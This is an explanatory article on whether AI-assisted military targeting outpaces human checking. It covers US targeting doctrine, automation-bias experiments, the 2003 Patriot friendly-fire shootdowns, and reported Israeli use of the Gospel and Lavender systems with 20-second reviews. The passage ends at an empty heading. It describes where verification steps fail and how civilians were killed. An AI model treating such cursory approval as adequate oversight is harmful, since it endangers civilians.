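# The concern that AI military targeting outpaces human authentication of targets

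## How a military target is proposed, checked and approved

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may no longer guarantee human control over strikes that artificial intelligence (AI) helps to plan. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this as a warning that software may propose targets faster than people can confirm what they are.

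Armed forces had procedures for confirming targets long before they had AI, and much of the US procedure is public. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which US forces follow in joint operations unless a commander judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016) explains how analysts build a target file, and their *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected sites and civilian harm. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets. The older texts describe the steps in detail, but deadlines and database names may have changed since.

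### One building, from database to strike

In a hypothetical example, a foreign army stores missile parts in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Some years later, the army leaves and the building becomes a clinic.

The warehouse enters the process as a record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national store of military intelligence on foreign sites. The record holds an identification number, a name, a position and a category code for the building's function. Only organisations with special rights can change the controlled records, and everyone else has to file a change request. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The warehouse, now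 a clinic, therefore stays listed as a missile store until someone notices the change and gets the record updated.

In the next stage, target development, an analyst nominates the warehouse and opens an electronic target folder. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the folder's minimum contents (name, location, function and so on) come from the MIDB record wherever it has them. The analyst adds what the building does for the enemy, why it matters, what a strike should achieve and what stands nearby. The analyst must also check that the existing description is current and accurate, which is the first chance to find the clinic. If that check is hasty, the old function appears in both the record and the folder, and the folder seems to corroborate the record it was copied from. A separate quality-control review then tests whether the file is complete and properly documented,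 so a thorough file can pass even if the building has changed hands.

Specialists later set the aimpoints, the exact spots that weapons should hit, and only certified analysts may measure them. This precision applies to where the weapon lands and does not help establish who is inside. The target graphics, which are annotated images of the site, must be revalidated as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis, and every five years in ordinary planning. Under the five-year schedule, a clinic could open at the site and treat patients for four years between routine revalidations.

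Vetting is the formal check on the intelligence. The commander's staff sends the folder to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each votes on whether the building serves the enemy in the way recorded in the database, not on whether to strike it. An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree, or abstain if it has no relevant intelligence or expertise. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff may not record an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target.

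Under Joint Chiefs of Staff rules, a routine vetting answer takes ten working days. An expedited one takes at most 48 hours and needs a specific justification. A command should send about 20 targets per session, because the agencies have limited capacity. A staff can justify asking for more targets or faster answers, but the figures show what pace the officers who wrote the rules thought would allow proper vetting. Generating hundreds of candidates a day would overwhelm this vetting process.

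Vetting is also optional. The 2016 standards let commanders skip it, with a warning that doing so may significantly raise their operational risk. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against vetting every target, because it would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for difficult cases. They advised commanders to reserve vetting for sites at high risk of mischaracterisation or with possible dual civilian and military use. This rationing is sensible, but commanders would be unlikely to send the warehouse for vetting, because its old record has a confident label that gives them no reason to doubt it.

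During validation, operations officers check whether a strike on the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire). A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the joint force commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides. The target goes through validation twice, first for planning and then for attack. Lawyers also advise at other points, including when the commander approves the final list. But if the warehouse was wrongly identified as a missile store before legal review, a lawyer who reads that identification will still advise, correctly, that a missile store is a military objective.

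Staff also compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of places such as schools, hospitals and embassies that forces may not attack. Under a 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander of US forces in each region approves the list for that region and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. A division of the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the data on educational, religious, cultural and similar sites, and the agency's medical intelligence centre handles health facilities. The list has its own specialists and purpose, but it must also be stored in MIDB. Comparing the site with the list could identify the clinic, but only if someone has told those specialists about it. Entries can also become outdated because a hospital or school can lose its protection when an enemy uses it for military purposes.

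Then trained analysts estimate civilian harm. The method has up to five levels, from an initial check of what lies within the weapon's effects radius to a casualty estimate that uses population-density tables. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The method mostly takes the target's identity as settled. The 2015 revision reworded its first question to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the estimator's job. If a clinic is recorded as a store, the estimate may therefore leave out its patients, and a case that the Secretary should decide may be decided several levels lower in the chain of command.

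Before the joint force commander decides, specialists condense each target folder into a short brief, and planners merge the nominations into one prioritised list. The commander approves, amends or rejects the list, normally after a summary briefing, and orders then go to the units. During execution, the staff should check again that planned targets still serve the objectives and that their locations are accurate. For planned targets, these last steps mainly confirm earlier decisions. Damage assessment begins after the strike.

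Each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be, and a target that passes the limit comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. Before that limit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for new vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in what the site does, so an unobserved change does not prompt a new check.

The number of steps therefore makes the process look safer than it is. Many offices handle the warehouse's file, but most of them check only whether it is complete, legal or consistent with the plan. Only a few people compare the file with the building: the analyst who reviews the record, the agencies if the commander asks them, and whoever looks at recent imagery. If they miss the clinic, everyone after them can do their job properly and still approve the strike. The officers who wrote the standards knew how much depended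 on this early work. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) points to a passage in bold type which warns that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

### Authentication, approval and the duty to verify

US doctrine divides the checking of targets among vetting, validation and positive identification, the last of which means recognising a target from its observed characteristics. Critics and journalists call all three "authentication". Doctrine does not use the word for these checks, and in military usage it more often means proof that a message or an order is genuine. The broader use is still helpful because it covers what matters to people in a targeted building, which is that a person checks, before a strike, that the proposed target is what its file describes and that forces may lawfully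 attack it.

Approval is the decision by an authorised person to strike. An officer can approve a target after an hour with the imagery or after ten seconds with a one-line summary, and the signature looks the same. Much of the public argument uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that this phrase generally conveys some direct human involvement in a process, while "human on the loop" suggests oversight of it. Neither phrase specifies what the human knows or how long they have to find out, so a force can keep a person in the loop for every strike and still authenticate almost none of its targets.

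Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects and are not under special protection. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. The duty to verify applies to planners as well as to the officer who signs the approval, and signing alone does not fulfil it.

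The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its position is set out in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which requires commanders to take feasible precautions and to assess the available information in good faith. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military considerations, so commanders must be diligent but need not do everything possible. Under a July 2023 revision, attackers must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption gives the clinic limited protection because the available information about it is wrong.

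How much checking the law requires depends heavily on whether a larger workload lowers the standard of what is "feasible". A commander with a thousand targets to hit in a day might say that a few minutes on each is all that is practicable, but an obvious objection is that the commander chose that number. Neither the treaty nor the manual specifies how many minutes are enough. Legal experts told CNN that the speed AI brings to lethal decisions raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to take part. The law makes commanders responsible for those decisions and their consequences, but it places no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

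### Fixed sites and fleeting ones

The time available for checking depends partly on the target. The warehouse is a deliberate target: planners know it exists and can schedule action against it well ahead. A missile launcher that a drone spots on a road is a dynamic target, and staff usually have to deal with it within the current 24-hour period. They find it, fix its position, track it, choose a way to attack it, engage it and assess the result. Under the 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of rigour apply to both kinds of target, but the file on a dynamic target may contain less information. Officers can treat the target as fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. They still have to validate it and check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement. A single aircraft with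 both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly every step from finding the target to assessing the result, after much briefer coordination.

Analysts may have little time to check a launcher because its crew may drive it away. A warehouse stays where it is, so if analysts have only minutes to check one, the pressure comes from their own side, either because the commander wants many targets or because the commander wants to hit them all before the enemy can react. There can be good military reasons for that. But the concern about fixed sites is chiefly about throughput, the number of targets the process handles in a given time, and a commander has some control over it.

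### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

AI can enter this process as a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to decide on, or as an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that combines intelligence feeds and supports US target selection, is a decision-support system. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that both kinds of system affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

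Decision-support software could in principle help the clinic by comparing an old record with last week's imagery. It could also read the old record, rank the "missile store" highly and put it before an officer in seconds. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, observed that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check each other. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but people can hardly reconstruct how it reached its answer.

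The main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover this kind of software. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the policy office behind the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". The directive's central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, sets this rule beside its British and NATO counterparts. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive requires rigorous testing but does not require a person to approve each attack.

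The directive's definitions are meant to prevent weapons from engaging targets their operators never intended, so they depend on who selects the target after activation. A weapon is autonomous if it selects the target itself and semi-autonomous if it can engage only what an operator has selected. For semi-autonomous weapons, the policy treats the operator's choice as the safeguard. These categories remain in dispute, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. But a more exact definition would not bring software that proposes targets under the directive, because that software does not release weapons. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved raises no question of autonomous selection, even if a program proposed the coordinates and the officer barely looked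 at them.

A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems. For now, even the rules for weapons rest on the department's own authority. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), pointed out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress's approval.

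## Since the 1990s: accidents and experiments on how well people check machines

An operator's choice of target is a safeguard only if the operator checks a machine's recommendation before acting on it. Two accidents in 2003 and experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that people often skip this check, even when they know the machine makes mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. The battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to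 Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot crew did have a check, an "identification friend or foe" signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The battery sent the signal and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. But a missing reply was already one of the Patriot computer's criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile, so the check gave the crew little information beyond what the symbol on the screen already reflected.

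The RAF inquiry found many other contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

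After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order gave the system permission to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

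US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, two of which were friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the causes for the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who had asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as part of the explanation. He traces it to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but training did not reflect this. Crews practised rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had trained them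 to do.

The Patriot system used in 2003 had an older kind of automation, and its crews had far less time than analysts normally have for a fixed site. Even so, both accidents happened with a trained person at the controls, which is evidence against the idea that having one is enough.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine misses

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the Tornado's attackers did. An officer would make the same kind of error by approving a strike on a clinic that the software lists as a missile store. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer might overlook a school that has opened next to a real missile store because the software raised no alert.

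The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

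Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. They made these errors even though they believed, on average, that the aid announced only about 81% of events. It actually announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

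Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But over all 100 events, the aided group gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aid improved responses in ordinary cases but worsened them in the few where it failed. A commander who judged targeting software by its average results could therefore see a real improvement and miss that the software had made human checking worse.

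Skitka also tested whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an emergency in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed over which engine to shut down. Each question gave the reliability of both sources. The students mostly chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. If the same is true of targeting staff, the layout of the screen matters a great deal. An officer might notice a playground if recent imagery appears beside an old record, but may never look at the imagery if it is in another program.

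Tests of a decision aid for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile were closer to strike planning. More automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance when they had to make retargeting decisions, and the tests showed a potential for automation bias.

### Experiments with AI advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

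Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer at first, then less willing as it grows. But a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. In practice rounds without time pressure, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers than about how often people abandon a sound judgement.

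In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model estimated the rates at 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

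The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and her co-authors think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for both, but the two groups also took the survey three years apart.

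This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but the experiment may well understate how often an officer reviewing a machine's nomination would defer to it. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas such an officer usually starts from the machine's answer and has no earlier judgement of their own to defend.

Too little trust can also be dangerous. In the same experiment, participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials where it contradicted them, and cadets did so as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. If staff routinely ignored good warnings, software that compared strike plans with current maps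 of schools would save few people.

Reviewing a target file is more like checking a document than recognising an aircraft. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures from tables in company emissions reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's work but planted the errors themselves, modelling them on a language model's mistakes. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. In a target file, a mistyped coordinate resembles a spelling error, while a building listed with the wrong function resembles the kind that workers usually missed.

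Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's flagged fewer errors than workers who only had to mark a figure as wrong. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the result shows how extra work can discourage objections. Objecting can also take more work than approving in the US targeting process. An officer who approves a target lets the file move on, while an analyst who thinks the database is wrong may have to file a change request and find evidence for it.

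### What time pressure adds

People in these experiments deferred to machines and missed unflagged events even without extreme haste. Time pressure can make their judgement worse, but the evidence on how much is more limited than the public argument suggests. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often. Those rounds combined shorter times with more heavily obscured aircraft, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the shorter times. In a study of Tomahawk strike planning, people under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had little time. In their own data, workers who took longer missed fewer errors after adjustment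 for other differences, but they also raised more false alarms.

Early reports from Gaza described reviews of AI-generated targets that lasted only seconds, so a limit of seven or ten seconds for a decision about a strike may be less artificial than it seems. Kahn and colleagues, however, think those reports are probably wrong.

More time helps only if it brings new information. The Patriot crew would have benefited from waiting because the Tornado's path was about to change. A file that lists a clinic as a missile store will still be wrong an hour later unless someone uses the hour to look at recent imagery or ask a person who knows the town. Slowing approvals down without giving staff better evidence would achieve little. But a commander who allows only seconds for each target makes it practically impossible for staff to seek that evidence.

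### One school among a thousand targets

Suppose a list contains 1,000 proposed targets, of which 999 are valid and one is a school. An officer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. A careful officer might have a 90% chance of catching the school but wrongly question 2% of the valid targets. The careful officer would probably catch the school but delay about 20 valid targets, and a commander in a hurry would see that officer as the worse of the two.

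In laboratory searches, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items seldom appear, partly because searchers who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. An officer who has approved hundreds of sound targets in a row is in a similar position, though the officer's task is more complicated.

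Patriot had a version of this problem in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a tiny chance of error each time was enough to produce a shootdown. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which most objects on the screen would be hostile, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. On a target list, protected sites are the exception, but staff make the same mistake if they treat every item as an ordinary target.

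A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Invented figures show what this could mean for targeting. If 1% of 10,000 nominated targets are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, 30 wrong targets get through. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1% but reviewers, trusting it more, catch only 30% of the errors, seven get through. Civilians are much safer, even though the human check is weaker. But if the commander uses the better software to approve 50,000 targets instead of 10,000, the number rises to 35. Whether more accurate software reduces total harm therefore depends partly on how many more strikes it leads commanders to approve.

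### What improves checking

Skitka's group tried several remedies in a second simulator study, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Explaining automation bias and the errors it causes helped students reject wrong instructions. Students given this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Adding a second crew member made no difference, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction did not help, and telling students that they must verify instructions did not reliably improve their performance.

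That last result is a problem for any plan to rely on training. Learning to look for something nobody has mentioned, such as a school missing from the no-strike list, is harder than learning to doubt a recommendation on the screen.

Feeling accountable may make people check machines more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The experimenters' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. The pilots were also likely to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so investigators should be cautious about an officer's sincere recollection of having checked a target. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Workers who were sceptical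 of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Skitka's engine scenario and the cadets' response to information about testing provide some support for displays that show how reliable a source is. Such displays need a measured reliability figure. A building record that nobody has revisited in years may not have one, and showing a high reliability score beside it could make matters worse.

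The evidence for compulsory second looks is mixed. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a machine's output independently. Yet a second crew member did not help Skitka's students, and the Patriot commanders' own attempt at a second look ended with the loss of the F/A-18. A second reviewer probably adds most by consulting a different source, since two officers who read the same outdated record can easily make the same mistake.

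Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little knowledge of the work, so they may make more errors than trained staff. But Skitka's students also had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them, whereas an intelligence analyst has no such gauge for what goes on inside a building. The evidence on experience is mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* points to research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of mammograms, and to a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, design and organisational processes can reduce it. The exact error rates from the laboratory should not be applied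 to a military headquarters, but it would be unwise to assume that professionals are immune.

The US Army's experience after 2003 supports that caution. The Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews how to question its classifications. Hawley credits these changes but says the Army did not substantially lengthen training or keep operators in their posts long enough to become proficient. He also warns that crews who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He reported in 2017 that in tests of later software upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

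## 2023 to 2025: target lists and short reviews in Gaza

Until 2023, most of the evidence on how people check machines came from accidents and laboratory studies. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, journalists covering Israel's war in Gaza reported that Israeli officers were approving machine-generated targets within seconds, which turned a general concern into an accusation against a particular army.

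By one account, the Israeli army began the war short of approved targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells a story from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. By 10 November, the military said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel, whose essay accuses Israel of genocide, argues that AI made the increase possible.

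### Gospel and the supply of targets

Two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, published the first detailed account of the software on 30 November 2023. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, official statements and Palestinian testimony. The sources described a largely AI-based system called Habsora, or Gospel, which processes large amounts of intelligence and recommends places to bomb. Many of the recommended targets were private homes where the system had located a suspected member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The target file for such a home also gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. A former intelligence officer said that an officer looked at each target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

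General Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, gave the best-known figure for Gospel's speed. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The comparison probably overstates the software's power. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, before it set up the AI-based targets centre Kochavi was describing. Analysts would have needed a century to prepare that many at 50 a year, so his lower figure must refer to a slow year or only some kinds of target.

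The number of targets struck is a steadier measure. The table gives the totals that +972 Magazine collected and the daily averages calculated from them.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

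The pace in 2023 was roughly two to four times that of the earlier wars. The bigger change was that the military could keep it up for longer, because an empty target list no longer forced a pause. Intelligence sources said the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014. In 2023, a senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

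Software was only part of the reason the target lists were so long. Of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days, the military classed 1,329 as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. A commander who accepts such weak links to Hamas will have a long list with or without AI. Staff also had a reason to hurry, according to a source from the targets centre, who said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and that there was no time to look deeply into any of them.

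### Lavender and the list of names

Four months after his article on Gospel, which proposed buildings as targets, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system that proposed people in *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024). He had interviewed six intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

According to the unnamed sources, the military trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Fortune (2024) repeated this description but had not verified the sources' claims.

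People choose the score above which a name goes on the list, and one officer told Abraham that the total kept changing with where the military set that threshold. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less certain matches. At its longest, the list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians, a number that depended on how much doubt the military accepted as well as on the software's output.

Abraham reported that the military authorised wholesale use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. That figure describes one sample at one time and depends on what the staff counted as membership. The people wrongly marked included some with only a loose connection to a militant group and some with none. Another automated system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes,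 where the military often bombed them at night.

### What the officers checked in 20 seconds

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own routine. Nobody has published a measured average. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes the officer, whom Abraham calls B. He said that staff at first checked the machine's output for errors, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell quickly from a recording of the voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond serving as a stamp of approval.

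Checking that a target was male made some sense, because the armed wings have no women and a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But the check caught almost no other errors. Lavender identified people partly by their phones. If a suspect had given his phone to his wife, her voice on the recording would expose the error, but if he had given it to his son or brother, the wrong man would pass the check.

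Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a name, so the short review left open whether the man belonged to an armed group and whether he still used the phone. It also could not establish whether he would be at home when the bomb fell. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), an article about the authors' documentary of the same name, reports that in many cases the intended target was not there. +972 Magazine recounts one such case from early in the war, based on Amnesty International's findings. A strike on a building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children, while the Hamas member who lived on an upper floor was out. Amnesty's finding doesn't establish whether either AI system had proposed the building.

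B.'s account differs from the laboratory cases of automation bias, in which people usually had the means to check but failed to use them. The Israeli officers reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and their commanders had told them they did not need to look further. Better training in how to question a machine would have changed little as long as commanders allowed this.

The process also involved more than the 20 seconds. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that, in B.'s own words, permission to bomb remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". This is a fair correction to the many retellings that omit it. However, the examination estimates who else would die and does not test whether the man is a militant. If he is not, the estimate wrongly counts him as one.

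Correctly identifying the target would not have protected his family either. One of the sources for the Gospel article said that under a general directive, "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. Even if an analyst spent a day proving that a man belonged to Hamas, the directive allowed an officer to bomb him at home with his wife and four children. Many of the deaths that critics attribute to AI followed from decisions about whom to attack, where, and how much harm to others to accept, and a faster supply of names multiplied the effect of those decisions.

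### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

At the reported 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 reported names would take roughly 206 hours, or just over two days for ten reviewers working ten-hour shifts. If each review had taken 20 minutes, the same ten people would have needed roughly 12,333 hours in total, or about four months.

Supporters of such software want to remove this bottleneck. A 2021 book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. But the four-month figure assumes only ten reviewers. Thirty-six people on the same shifts could have spent 20 minutes on every name within the first 35 days of the war, and Kochavi had said that the targets centre alone included hundreds of officers and soldiers.

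The burden on staff would probably have been higher than this estimate. Reviewers need Arabic and training, and the military wanted the same people for other work in those weeks. A check made in October may be out of date by December. Some names would take hours to settle, and 20 minutes is still far less than the ten working days that US rules allow for routine vetting. But the military did not strike all 37,000 people, and staff could have saved the longer review for those it was about to attack.

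With an error rate of 10%, the list would have contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. If the longer review had caught all of them, it would have taken a little over three extra hours of staff time for each person removed, or about 3.6 hours if it had caught only 90%. An army at war might still refuse to spend that time, but the figures don't support the idea that the number of targets left no choice.

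### The Israeli military's reply

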